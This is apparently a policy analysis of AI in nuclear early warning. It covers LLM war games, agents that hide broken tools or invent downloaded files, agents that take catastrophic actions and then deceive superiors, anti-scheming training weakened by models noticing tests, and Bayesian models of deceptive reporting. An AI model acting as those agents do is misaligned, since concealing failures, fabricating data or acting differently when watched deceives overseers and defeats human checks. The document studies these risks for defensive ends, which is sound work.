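The choice of state mattered more than the added sentences. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias. States have different nuclear doctrines, and a model advising Pakistan might reasonably consider that Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, if a system that helps American analysts anticipate North Korea's actions has the same tendency in its forecasts, it could make a false report of a North Korean launch seem more plausible. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not test forecasts.

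The sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. The researchers did not vary deadlines, so their results neither confirm nor refute Payne's.

They also found that a model often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | Escalation prompts where all five answers matched | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
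| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this variation comes from the method, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A military user could choose a setting that makes the answers more uniform, but that would mostly hide the problem, since the user would keep getting one of several answers the model might have given.

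A president who hears a single recommendation can't see how much a system's recommendations vary. A system that recommends a nuclear threat may have recommended no escalation the last time somebody asked. Consistent recommendations don't prove good judgement either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The multiple-choice format had no option to ask for more information, which is an obvious response to a doubtful warning. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. The researchers also did not put the scenarios to human experts, so the study can't show whether the models are more or less warlike than the people they might advise.

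### Deceiving a rival and deceiving a superior

Payne writes that the models "spontaneously attempt deception", and his games provide good evidence for this. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced.

His most dramatic example is weaker evidence. In the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini, which had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. But on that turn GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose one, and the accident rule then made the attack more severe.

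In all these cases the models deceived their opponents. A president may want to bluff an enemy, and would expect an adviser to help with the bluff while telling the president the truth. Payne's models described their bluffs quite openly in the private reasoning he collected each turn, which is partly how he could study them. The games suggest that the models can work out what another party believes and exploit it. They provide no evidence that a model would do this to the person it works for, because the models had no superior to report to.

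### Agents that hide a broken tool

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, ran an experiment in which the superior was an ordinary user who wanted a job done. They gave 200 tasks to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out several steps by themselves. The tasks included answering a question from a file and downloading and analysing a document. The researchers had broken something in each task so that the agent could not complete it as asked. Nobody told the agents to lie or gave them a reason to.

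The researchers define "upward deception" as a final report that makes a job look successful when the full record of the agent's actions shows that the job failed. To count cases, they had an AI model read each agent's final answer and check simple things, such as whether the answer mentioned the failure or disclosed where its information came from. An agent that guessed or used another source still counted as honest if it disclosed this.

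| What was wrong | What the agent did without saying so | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool for reading the file did not work | Answered anyway | 63% | 28% (GPT-4.1), 98% (Kimi K2) |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76% | 55% (Llama 3.1), 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Used the other file | 54% | 3% (Llama 3.1), 90% (GLM-4.5) |
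| There was no tool for downloading the file | Concealed the failed download | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 98% (Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model) |
| The same | Invented the file | 22% | 5% (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 43% (Kimi K2) |
| The file did not exist | Concealed this | 58% | 0% (GPT-5), 83% (a DeepSeek model) |
| The same | Invented the file | 45% | 0% (GPT-5), 70% (a DeepSeek model) |

The paper gives 61 per cent as the average for concealing that a file did not exist, but its own figures for the eleven models average 58. GPT-5 judged all the reports and was also one of the models tested, which is not ideal. But its own scores were poor on several kinds of task, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

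The agents' behaviour was worse than is clear from the percentages. The logs show that agents often noted the failure, with lines such as "Dose found: None", before giving a confident answer. In the most serious cases, agents wrote entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names, and then analysed them as if they had downloaded them.

Guo and colleagues don't claim that the agents planned to deceive. They think training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that an agent can easily treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch. Under the stricter definition given earlier, deception also requires that the false belief serve the system's objective, and the belief that the job was finished arguably does. Even if the reports were not deceptive, they were not honest, because they left out something that would have changed what the user did next.

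Similar behaviour in a warning centre could defeat dual phenomenology. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, and the radar feed fails. An agent like these might invent plausible radar tracks, or derive them from the satellite data without disclosing it. The officer would then see two kinds of sensor in agreement when only one was working. Guo and colleagues did not test this scenario, but unavailable sources are common enough that designers should expect them.

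A few sentences of instruction reduced concealment a lot, though the paper's abstract describes "only limited reductions". The researchers told three of the models that had done badly not to guess and to report any problem. Concealment fell from 64 to 25 per cent for a DeepSeek model, from 78 to 30 for GLM-4.5 and from 83 to 50 for Kimi K2. But a system that hides a quarter of its failures would still be useless for nuclear warning.

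The three models also concealed failures less often, by 23 to 40 percentage points, when the researchers stopped requiring a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. Warning centres rely on fixed formats. On Blair's timetable, a team must declare no, medium or high confidence within minutes of a detection. If a form has no entry for "radar feed lost", an AI system may choose one of the confidence levels instead.

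### Agents that act and then lie about it

The failures in those tasks were mundane. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent can take a catastrophic action by itself and a superior later asks about it. Most of the models took the catastrophic action in 13 to 99 per cent of runs. When a superior questioned them, the agents deceived the superior in an average of 40 per cent of cases in one war scenario and 20 per cent in the other.

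Xu and colleagues also found that agents could disobey direct commands, and that models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. This counts against the idea that better models will solve the problem without special effort, though the models in the study are now old.

The design made bad behaviour more likely. The researchers built stress into the scenarios, gave the agents a fixed set of answers, and looked for situations in which being helpful, harmless and honest conflict. The results show that such behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur elsewhere. The rate differed greatly between the two war scenarios, which suggests that it depends heavily on the details.

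The catastrophic actions have little bearing on launch decisions as long as governments keep their promise to leave those decisions to humans. The deception is more relevant, because an officer who doubts a report will naturally question the system that produced it, perhaps by asking whether a second sensor has confirmed the launch. If the system deceives its questioner in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, the officer can put very little trust in a reassuring answer.

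### Training against covert actions, and models that notice a test

Developers can try to train this behaviour away. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a 2025 attempt with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The two organisations measured "covert actions", defined as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", and found them in models from several companies, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research's examples include lying, sabotaging useful work and deliberately underperforming in tests.

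The researchers then trained versions of o3 and a smaller OpenAI model to read and reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 tests, the share of cases in which o3 took covert actions fell from 13.0 per cent before the training to 0.4 per cent afterwards, according to the summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. This is the most encouraging result in the research on machine honesty described here.

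But the models often recognised that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that they frequently mentioned this in their written reasoning, and that the researchers showed that recognising the tests partly caused the lower rates. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect models behaving well because they recognised a test, and a model that had only become better at spotting tests could score as well as one that had become honest. Apollo Research argues that it matters why the behaviour changed, and that training of this kind should still work when a model knows it is being tested and when it meets situations very unlike its training.

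It's unclear how much of the fall from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent this explains, and it could be a small part. This uncertainty is a particular problem for nuclear warning because, before a real attack, a warning system would handle almost nothing but routine launches, tests and exercises. Exercises differ from real attacks in small ways. If a model could detect those differences, a perfect record in exercises would not show how it reports when it takes the situation to be real.

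Awareness of being tested probably distorts the two kinds of study in opposite directions. It may lower the measured rate of deception, because a model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than usual, and raise the measured rate of nuclear use, because a model that recognises a war game has little reason to hold back. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but this may not have affected the models' choices. Payne describes his scenarios as "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and a score.

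### From the experiments to a launch decision

There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to the nuclear chain of command. One is that much missile-warning software isn't a language model. A program that filters out false missile tracks doesn't try to please a superior or to look as if it has finished a task, so the experiments on deception don't apply to it. It can still be badly wrong because of a fault or a misidentification, as the Patriot's computer was about the Tornado.

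There is also no public evidence of a language model anywhere between the warning sensors and the launch crews. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and the promises of the seven nuclear-armed states support his claim. The war games therefore test models in a role that no government says it wants to give them.

A purpose-built military system might also behave quite differently from the general models in these studies. Its designers could have ordinary software, rather than the language model, report a lost data feed, and they could train the model on the kinds of failure it will meet. Jensen and colleagues recommend separate tests for any model in actual use, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its answers. Those changes could make the answers better or worse.

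The main reply is that a language model can affect a launch decision without being in the launch chain. Jensen and colleagues point out that such models may shape the assessments and options that reach the people in charge. The American military already uses them for intelligence work, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. The tools that the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking would be much more like the agents Guo and colleagues tested than like a missile classifier, because they would have to gather material from many sources, some of which will sometimes be missing.

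This reply is convincing for false reports but much less so for reckless recommendations. Nobody asks a tool that summarises intelligence whether to launch, so the rates of nuclear use in Payne's games are weak evidence about the dangers of such a tool. The hidden failures in the office tasks are better evidence, even though those tasks did not involve nuclear weapons.

Shanahan's example of the AI-assisted troop summary shows how this could happen. Suppose two of twelve reports won't open, and those two describe the movements as a scheduled exercise. An agent that behaved like those in the benchmark might summarise the other ten and present the result as a summary of all twelve. The adversary would then appear to be preparing for war. If a satellite system misidentified sunlight as missiles, the officers judging whether an attack was plausible would have that summary in front of them. The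 analyst could have found the problem by trying to open the two files, but would have seen no reason to in the summary.

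## How much a human check adds: a calculation with faulty, linked and deceptive reports

An officer who sees an attack warning already has some idea of how likely an attack is that day, and may have other evidence too. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a new report should change that estimate. This section applies it to a few invented numbers to show how much a human check adds when reports are faulty, when they share a fault, and when someone chooses what they contain.

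To find the chance that a warning is true, divide the number of real attacks that produce such a warning by the number of all occasions that produce it. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the prior, the estimated chance of an attack before the warning arrives. P(W | A) is the chance of a warning if there is an attack, and P(W | not A) is the chance of a warning if there isn't.

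### Two sensors and two screens

Suppose an attack is under way on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when an officer checks for one. A satellite and a radar each report 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of occasions without an attack. These numbers are fictional. The table shows what would happen over a million checks.

| What the officer sees | Real attacks | Quiet occasions | Chance of an attack |
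| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A satellite alarm | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The same alarm on a second screen | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, independent | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, when a tenth of false alarms share a cause | 980 | 1,089 | 47% |
| A satellite alarm, but nothing on a radar that should see the missiles by now | 10 | 9,890 | 0.1% |

After one alarm, the probability of a real attack is only 9 per cent. Quiet occasions far outnumber attacks, so even a rare error produces ten false alarms for every true one.

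The other rows are easier to follow as odds, which start at 1 to 999. The satellite is 99 times as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as on a quiet occasion, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 99. An alarm from an independent radar multiplies them by 99 again. A second screen that takes its data from the satellite leaves them unchanged, because it repeats the satellite's alarm whether true or false. An officer who mistook that screen for independent confirmation would put the probability of an attack at 91 per cent, when the correct figure is 9 per cent.

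In the fourth row, one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, such as an error in software that processes data from both. These shared causes produce 999 double false alarms, against about 90 from coincidence, so the radar's alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 9. Adding more sensors with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared fault would set them all off and the probability that an attack is real could never pass 50 per cent. If only one in a hundred false alarms had a shared cause, that probability would rise to 83 per cent. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, which concluded more generally that redundant sensors are very unlikely to err together unless they can fail in the same way.

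This calculation can treat a person as another sensor. Suppose an officer has separate evidence and uses it to confirm 99 per cent of true alarms and reject 90 per cent of false ones. The officer's agreement would raise the probability that an alarm is true from 9 per cent to about 50. An officer who can only read the satellite's screen confirms true and false alarms at the same rate, so the probability stays at 9 per cent, however experienced or careful the officer is.

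Research on alarms in factories and cockpits supports this. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed people acting as "alerted monitors" behind an automatic alarm. As *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* summarises their result, the pair may do better than the person alone only if the alarm raises relatively few false alarms. That is hard to achieve when the danger is rare and designers also want the alarm to miss very little. In one experiment, a person and an automatic alarm working together became worse at telling abnormal states from normal ones as the information they relied on overlapped more.

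### The estimate before the alarm

In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack goes up. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a single satellite alarm brings the probability to 92 per cent, slightly higher than two independent alarms did in calm times. Worrying intelligence can therefore raise the probability about as much as a second independent alarm.

The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) to their model of accidental nuclear war quotes Blair, who wrote that NORAD once gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. Intelligence of rising tension plus one false alarm from a sensor could therefore have been enough for high confidence in an attack. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD would also have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because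 saboteurs might have caused it. That had some logic, but a breakdown could then have made officers more certain of an attack while leaving them with less information.

The incomplete troop summary described in the previous section does not mention missiles, but it could raise officers' estimate of the chance of an attack. If that estimate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, one satellite fault could be enough to convince them that an attack was under way. If the same AI system had also processed the satellite data, two of NORAD's three kinds of evidence would depend on that system.

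Smaller changes in the prior can also alter the decision. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a remark about the possibility of Russian nuclear use going from 5 to 15 per cent. That remark was not about a missile attack on the United States, but the same change in this example's prior would raise the probability of an attack after one alarm from 84 to 95 per cent. A leader who had decided to launch only at 90 per cent would wait with the lower prior and launch with the higher one, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure the difference between them.

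### When someone chooses the reports

A broken sensor gives false alarms at a rate that doesn't depend on what officers believe. Someone who chooses the reports can decide how often they are false, taking the officers' beliefs into account.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, modelled this with a prosecutor who wants convictions regardless of guilt. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

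The prosecutor can't go further because the judge's beliefs must average to her prior. If she is certain of innocence in 40 per cent of cases and 50 per cent sure of guilt in the other 60 per cent, her average belief in guilt is 30 per cent. So when a person starts below the level of certainty needed to act, the largest share of cases in which a reporter can get that person to act is the prior divided by that level.

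If a leader in a crisis has a prior of 10 per cent that an attack is real and launches only at 90 per cent certainty, a reporter can cause a launch in at most 10/90, or 11.1 per cent, of such crises. In 810 crises there would be 81 real attacks. A reporter that aimed to cause launches would announce all 81 and invent 9 more, so that exactly 90 per cent of its warnings were true. If it invented a tenth, the leader would be less than 90 per cent sure and would stop acting on the warnings. Each of the nine mistaken launches would be a catastrophe, but the leader's knowledge of the reporter's policy prevents mistaken launches in the other 720 crises without an attack.

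The prosecutor must report the full result of the investigation honestly, but a deceptive warning system is not bound to do so. The limit still applies to such a system if the person receiving its reports draws the right conclusions from its incentives. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, under this condition, a sender who is free to lie or conceal can gain no more than one who must report everything honestly. If the person receiving the reports knew that a system always aimed for a launch and could report anything, its warnings would carry no information and would probably never lead to a launch.

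If the leader wrongly assumes every report is honest, the limit disappears. The reporter can announce an attack in all 810 crises and cause 810 launches, 729 of them mistaken.

The reason is one term of Bayes' rule, P(W | not A), the probability of a warning when there is no attack. A leader who believes the warnings come from an honest sensor sets it at 1 per cent and becomes 92 per cent certain of an attack. But if the reporter announces an attack every time, the true value is 100 per cent, and the leader should stay at the prior of 10 per cent. More frequent lies should make each warning less believable, but the trusting leader keeps the term at 1 per cent, so the reporter loses no credibility however often it lies.

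The theory applies to decision-makers who understand how the information is generated (Kamenica, 2019), which is a demanding assumption. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that people often treat incoming messages as independent and truthful because working out the alternatives is too hard. An officer would have to infer an AI system's reporting policy from tests and its past record, and this evidence would mislead the officer if the system behaved differently in exercises than in real operations.

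Assuming that sources are independent is dangerous even for someone who knows exactly how reliable each one is. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a sender who controls enough sources can lead a person who thinks they are independent to almost any belief. In one of their examples, ten sources are each right 60 per cent of the time, and the person initially considers two possibilities equally likely. The sender has all ten sources give the right answer a third of the time, and only four the rest of the time. Each source is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the person expects about six of the ten to be right, so when only four are, the person believes the six that are wrong. The sender succeeds in two-thirds of cases, compared with one-third with a single source.

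Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, because the sender coordinates the sources perfectly and the person doesn't suspect that they are linked. Even so, whoever controlled a system that merges many feeds would be in something like the sender's position, and a longer list of feeds would probably reassure the officer.

### A real attack that nobody believes

The opposite error is to dismiss a true warning. In the worked example, the satellite alone misses 10 attacks in 1,000. Requiring the radar to agree doubles that to 20 but cuts the false alarms from 9,990 to 100, which seems worthwhile. However, a leader who has only these two sensors and demands 99 per cent certainty would dismiss every real attack, because two alarms raise the probability of an attack from the prior of 1 in 1,000 to no more than 91 per cent.

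How certain a state should be of an attack before launching depends on how bad each mistake would be. A threshold of 90 per cent implies that a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack. A state that could still retaliate after an attack can set the threshold much higher. Common Dreams (2015) quotes American and Russian generals who argued for this reason that both countries could safely give up launch on warning.

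Others worried that the forces would survive but the command system would not. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* recounts the argument that nobody could be certain of avoiding paralysis, and that retaliation after an attack would be much less effective. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) treats the choice of policy as depending partly on the warning's reliability. A state that depends on warning can't distrust all of it. An officer who ignores every report stays at the prior probability of attack and never acts on any alarm, false or true. An enemy who knew this could attack the forces that depended on the warning.

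If an enemy planted enough false alarms to raise each sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 to 10 per cent, and the officers adjusted for this correctly, two alarms from a real attack would make them only 9 per cent certain of it. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more while the situation changes.

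Knowing a reporter's policy gives much less protection when the aim is to hide an attack. In the crisis with a prior of 10 per cent, the leader does nothing by default, so a reporter could hide attacks by sending the same reassuring message every time. The leader would learn nothing from it and, without evidence from another source, would stay at 10 per cent and do nothing in all 81 real attacks.

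### The earlier cases in these terms

The middle column gives the closest of the three situations, though some cases fit more than one.

| Case | Situation | What the second report or check added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data at NORAD, 1979 | Fault | Matching screens added nothing; satellites and radars showing no attack cancelled the warning |
| NORAD's faulty chip, 1980 | Fault | Data that bypassed the chip cancelled the warning |
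| Petrov's satellites, 1983 | Fault | Almost nothing yet, because the radars could not have seen real missiles |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Shared cause | Nothing, because officers repeated one man's announcement |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Shared cause | Nothing, because the missing IFF reply had already helped to produce the symbol |
| Natanz, early attack | Chosen report | Nothing, because screens and alarms used the same recording |
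| Male-only checks in Gaza | Fault | Very little, because most wrongly marked people would also pass |
| Minab school, 2026 | Shared cause | Nothing from the recommendation, which rested on the old database entry |
| AI agents that swapped files | Chosen report | Nothing, because the user credited a source the agent had not read |

The agents belong under chosen reports whether or not they planned to deceive anyone.

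In Petrov's case, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior probability of an attack. If his satellite had been as reliable as the one in the example, the even odds he later described would correspond to a prior of 1 in 100. A colleague who believed the tense talk of that autumn and started from 1 in 10 would have been 92 per cent sure of an attack after the same alarm, before considering how few missiles it showed.

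### Published models, and the numbers nobody has

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to replace invented numbers with real ones in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events and failures that must combine to cause a disaster, and took false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. Those records list between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, and either none or two a year serious enough for a threat assessment conference. The model put the median chance of a mistaken American or Russian launch at 0.9 per cent a year and the mean at 2 per cent. The 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold difference.

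Part of that range comes from the human check, which the model represents as the probability that leaders would launch on a false warning that had reached the highest level. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one relevant case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that Russia initially took for a possible submarine-launched missile. Russian leaders did not retaliate. A standard formula turns that one case into an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. They acknowledge that such choices probably overstate some probabilities, while the failures missing from the model could make the total too low. These figures are hardly better than the invented ones as estimates of how often a leader would catch a false warning.

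In older models, the risk of accidental war depends on how much confirmation a state requires before launching. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for acting on one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for waiting until two kinds agree, which differs slightly from how the terms are used elsewhere. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh found accidental war "not very probable" with launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

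Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as independent random events with constant rates. That assumption is reasonable for alarms caused by sunlight on clouds or failing chips, but it leaves out an attacker who waits for a crisis and a software error that recurs under the same conditions. Their model does include a terrorist nuclear explosion that leaders mistake for the other country's attack.

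The worked example has similar gaps. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is far too high for an ordinary look at a screen. With a prior of 1 in a million, even two independent alarms would raise the probability of an attack to only about 1 per cent. The false-alarm rate is probably too high as well, at least for a report of hundreds of missiles. Nobody can test the assumed 99 per cent detection rate for a mass attack, because none has happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes probabilities based on so little evidence as "fuzzy" and raises the question of how far a prudent decision should rely on them when the stakes are this high. The record of false alarms is also sparse, although Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, is fairly confident that the most serious nuclear incidents are known.

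There are also more than two possibilities. Missiles might have been launched as a test, by accident or in a small attack on another country, and evidence that distinguishes "missiles" from "no missiles" may not distinguish between these cases. One objection raised in a discussion of *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to AI, is that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases. A warning officer can shorten the list by asking a narrow question, such as whether missiles are heading for the United States, but would then also have to notice when the answer left out a fact that mattered.

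## Proposals for letting the human verify the machine, and the objections to them

Few published reforms aim to give the decision-maker independent evidence, though many reform sponsors agree that the current pledges fall short. In the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Most proposals would make the AI safer, limit what it can do, or slow the decision down, and those that would help an officer check a particular report have the fewest sponsors.

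The ratings below are a judgement drawn from the cases and experiments described so far.

| Proposal | Against faults | Against tampering | Against a deceptive AI | Adopted by a nuclear-armed state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning channel without AI | Strong | Strong, if an intruder can't reach both channels | Strong | Partly, in the direct sensor lines of 1980 |
| Displays that show sources and disagreement | Good | Weak | Weak, if the AI fills in the display | The Pentagon wants some of these features in new space-warning tools |
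| Training with wrong advice | Good | Some | Some | None known |
| Fail-safe reviews | Good | Good for existing weaknesses | Some | The United States has ordered one |
| Firebreaks | Little | Some | Stops actions, not false reports | None known |
| A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch | Good | Poor | Poor | None known |
| Honesty tests | Some | Poor | Some | None known for nuclear warning |
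| Lower alert | Good | Good | Good | Britain, in part |

### A warning channel without AI

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons: A Commonsense Approach*, imagines a fully automated process that turns sensor data into a confident recommendation for the national leader. This would technically keep the promise of a human in the loop, he writes, but the human would know only what the AI had supplied. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an article about the work of former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, made much the same point in 2018.

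The obvious remedy is a second channel with no AI in it, though neither text spells this out. Lin comes closest when he asks, as one of his six tests for judging a use of AI, whether the rest of the system would still work competently if the AI failed. For early warning, that would mean sending satellite and radar data to some officers through conventional software and letting them call up the raw data.

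The American command posts had something similar in 1980, when direct sensor data helped expose the faulty chip. A separate channel is also the best protection against a deceptive AI, because the AI can't alter data it never handles. It protects against tampering only to the extent that the channels are kept separate. If one contractor maintains both, an intruder who gets in through that contractor can reach both. Stuxnet apparently entered Natanz through contractors.

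The channel would need its own software and its own staff, and the staff would cost more. Raw infrared data show aurora and solar glare as well as missiles, and an officer who looked at them once a year would read them badly. Some officers would therefore have to use this channel on every shift, which would give up part of the labour that AI saves. Commanders would also need a rule for when the two channels disagree. They could model it on the Joint Chiefs' rule of June 1980, which required direct sensor data before forces moved. No nuclear-armed state is known to have promised to keep such a channel as it adopts AI.

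### Displays and training

The tools that the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking would show their sources and confidence. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that a good display would also keep satellite and radar findings separate and show whether each sensor has detected the reported missiles, has failed to detect them when it should have, or can't detect them yet. A radar that shows nothing is strong evidence against an attack only if it should have detected the missiles by then.

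Showing the sensor status would help with faults and has little downside beyond some clutter on the screen. But if the same AI writes that status, it could report a radar confirmation that never happened, much as the agents in the office tasks hid their broken tools. Conventional software should therefore write the status directly from the sensors.

Training with deliberately wrong advice has some experimental support. In the North Korea experiment, after seeing the AI fail once, people launched about as rarely as those with no AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) comes closest to a formal proposal. It draws on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists and lists the performance of human-AI teams among the things to test.

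Instructors who drill officers on false warnings would have to mix in true ones and count how many the officers wrongly dismissed. Otherwise, the officers might learn to reject every warning. Instructors would also have to keep the drills off the live system, since the false alarm of November 1979 began when simulated data appeared on real screens. Drills can teach officers to notice when two channels disagree, but not to detect a false report when every channel agrees.

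### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold periodic, independent reviews of its whole nuclear system to find ways AI could contribute to a mistaken launch. Its September 2026 article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, argues that older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but that AI may have made both assumptions invalid. It also argues that nobody can say what meaningful human control is if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments.

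In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), four other organisations joined the Initiative in backing fail-safe measures, including the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2022 to order an independent American review of nuclear safety and reliability, before the current generation of AI models existed.

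Outside reviewers are well placed to find a common-cause failure, such as two warning channels that share a processor, because nobody at a single console can see it. They could also find an analyst's AI-written summary before it reached a briefing. But the state would have to give outsiders access to some of its most secret systems. The findings would also apply only to the system as it was when the review ended, and a software update a month later could change how the AI reports.

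The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are preparing a list of more specific measures with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* sets out the plan. Specialists in AI and nuclear operations will draft the measures, exercises will test them for the United States, and experts on other nuclear-armed states will then judge whether they would work elsewhere.

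Two of the partners have already published examples. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, calls for layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. He cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, but doesn't claim that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

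These barriers would limit the damage an AI system could do by acting, and could stop a compromised tool from altering a sensor feed. They would not stop a false report, because the tool is authorised to write reports. A firebreak for information would have to work differently, for example by keeping unlabelled AI-written text out of warning assessments. Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI would be a step towards this.

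It also matters whether a barrier is built into the equipment or exists only as an order, because crews can misunderstand orders. According to Breaking Defense, after the Tornado was shot down in 2003, the US Army told Patriot crews to stop using automatic mode. One unit misunderstood a later order and switched automatic mode back on, and a navy pilot died.

### A number in place of a pledge

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose replacing the bare promise of human control with a maximum acceptable risk, an idea they borrow from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation and left engineers some freedom in how to meet it. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan give the example of keeping the risk of accidental launch under 1 in 10 million per year.

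Analysts would test a system against the ceiling with an event tree, which multiplies the frequency of an initial error by the chance that each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan describe a tree in which an AI hallucinates threat data, but they don't put numbers on it. As an illustration, suppose the AI does this once in ten years, automatic checks miss the error 1 time in 100, and operators who look at the source data also miss it 1 time in 100. Suppose too that leaders respond to 1 in 10 of the false warnings they receive by launching. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in a million per year, which is ten times the ceiling. If the operators get their source data through the same AI, their check may catch nothing, which would raise the risk to 1 in 10,000 per year.

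A pledge only to keep a human in the loop would not distinguish between those two systems, since both have one. The method's great merit is that it shows one to be a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

Real failure rates are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for a mistaken American or Russian launch, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times the ceiling, and even the low end of their range is 2,000 times too high. Either the existing system far exceeds the ceiling or nobody can measure it well enough to tell. Tampering and deception make measurement harder, because an attacker or a model that behaves differently in tests has no fixed failure rate.

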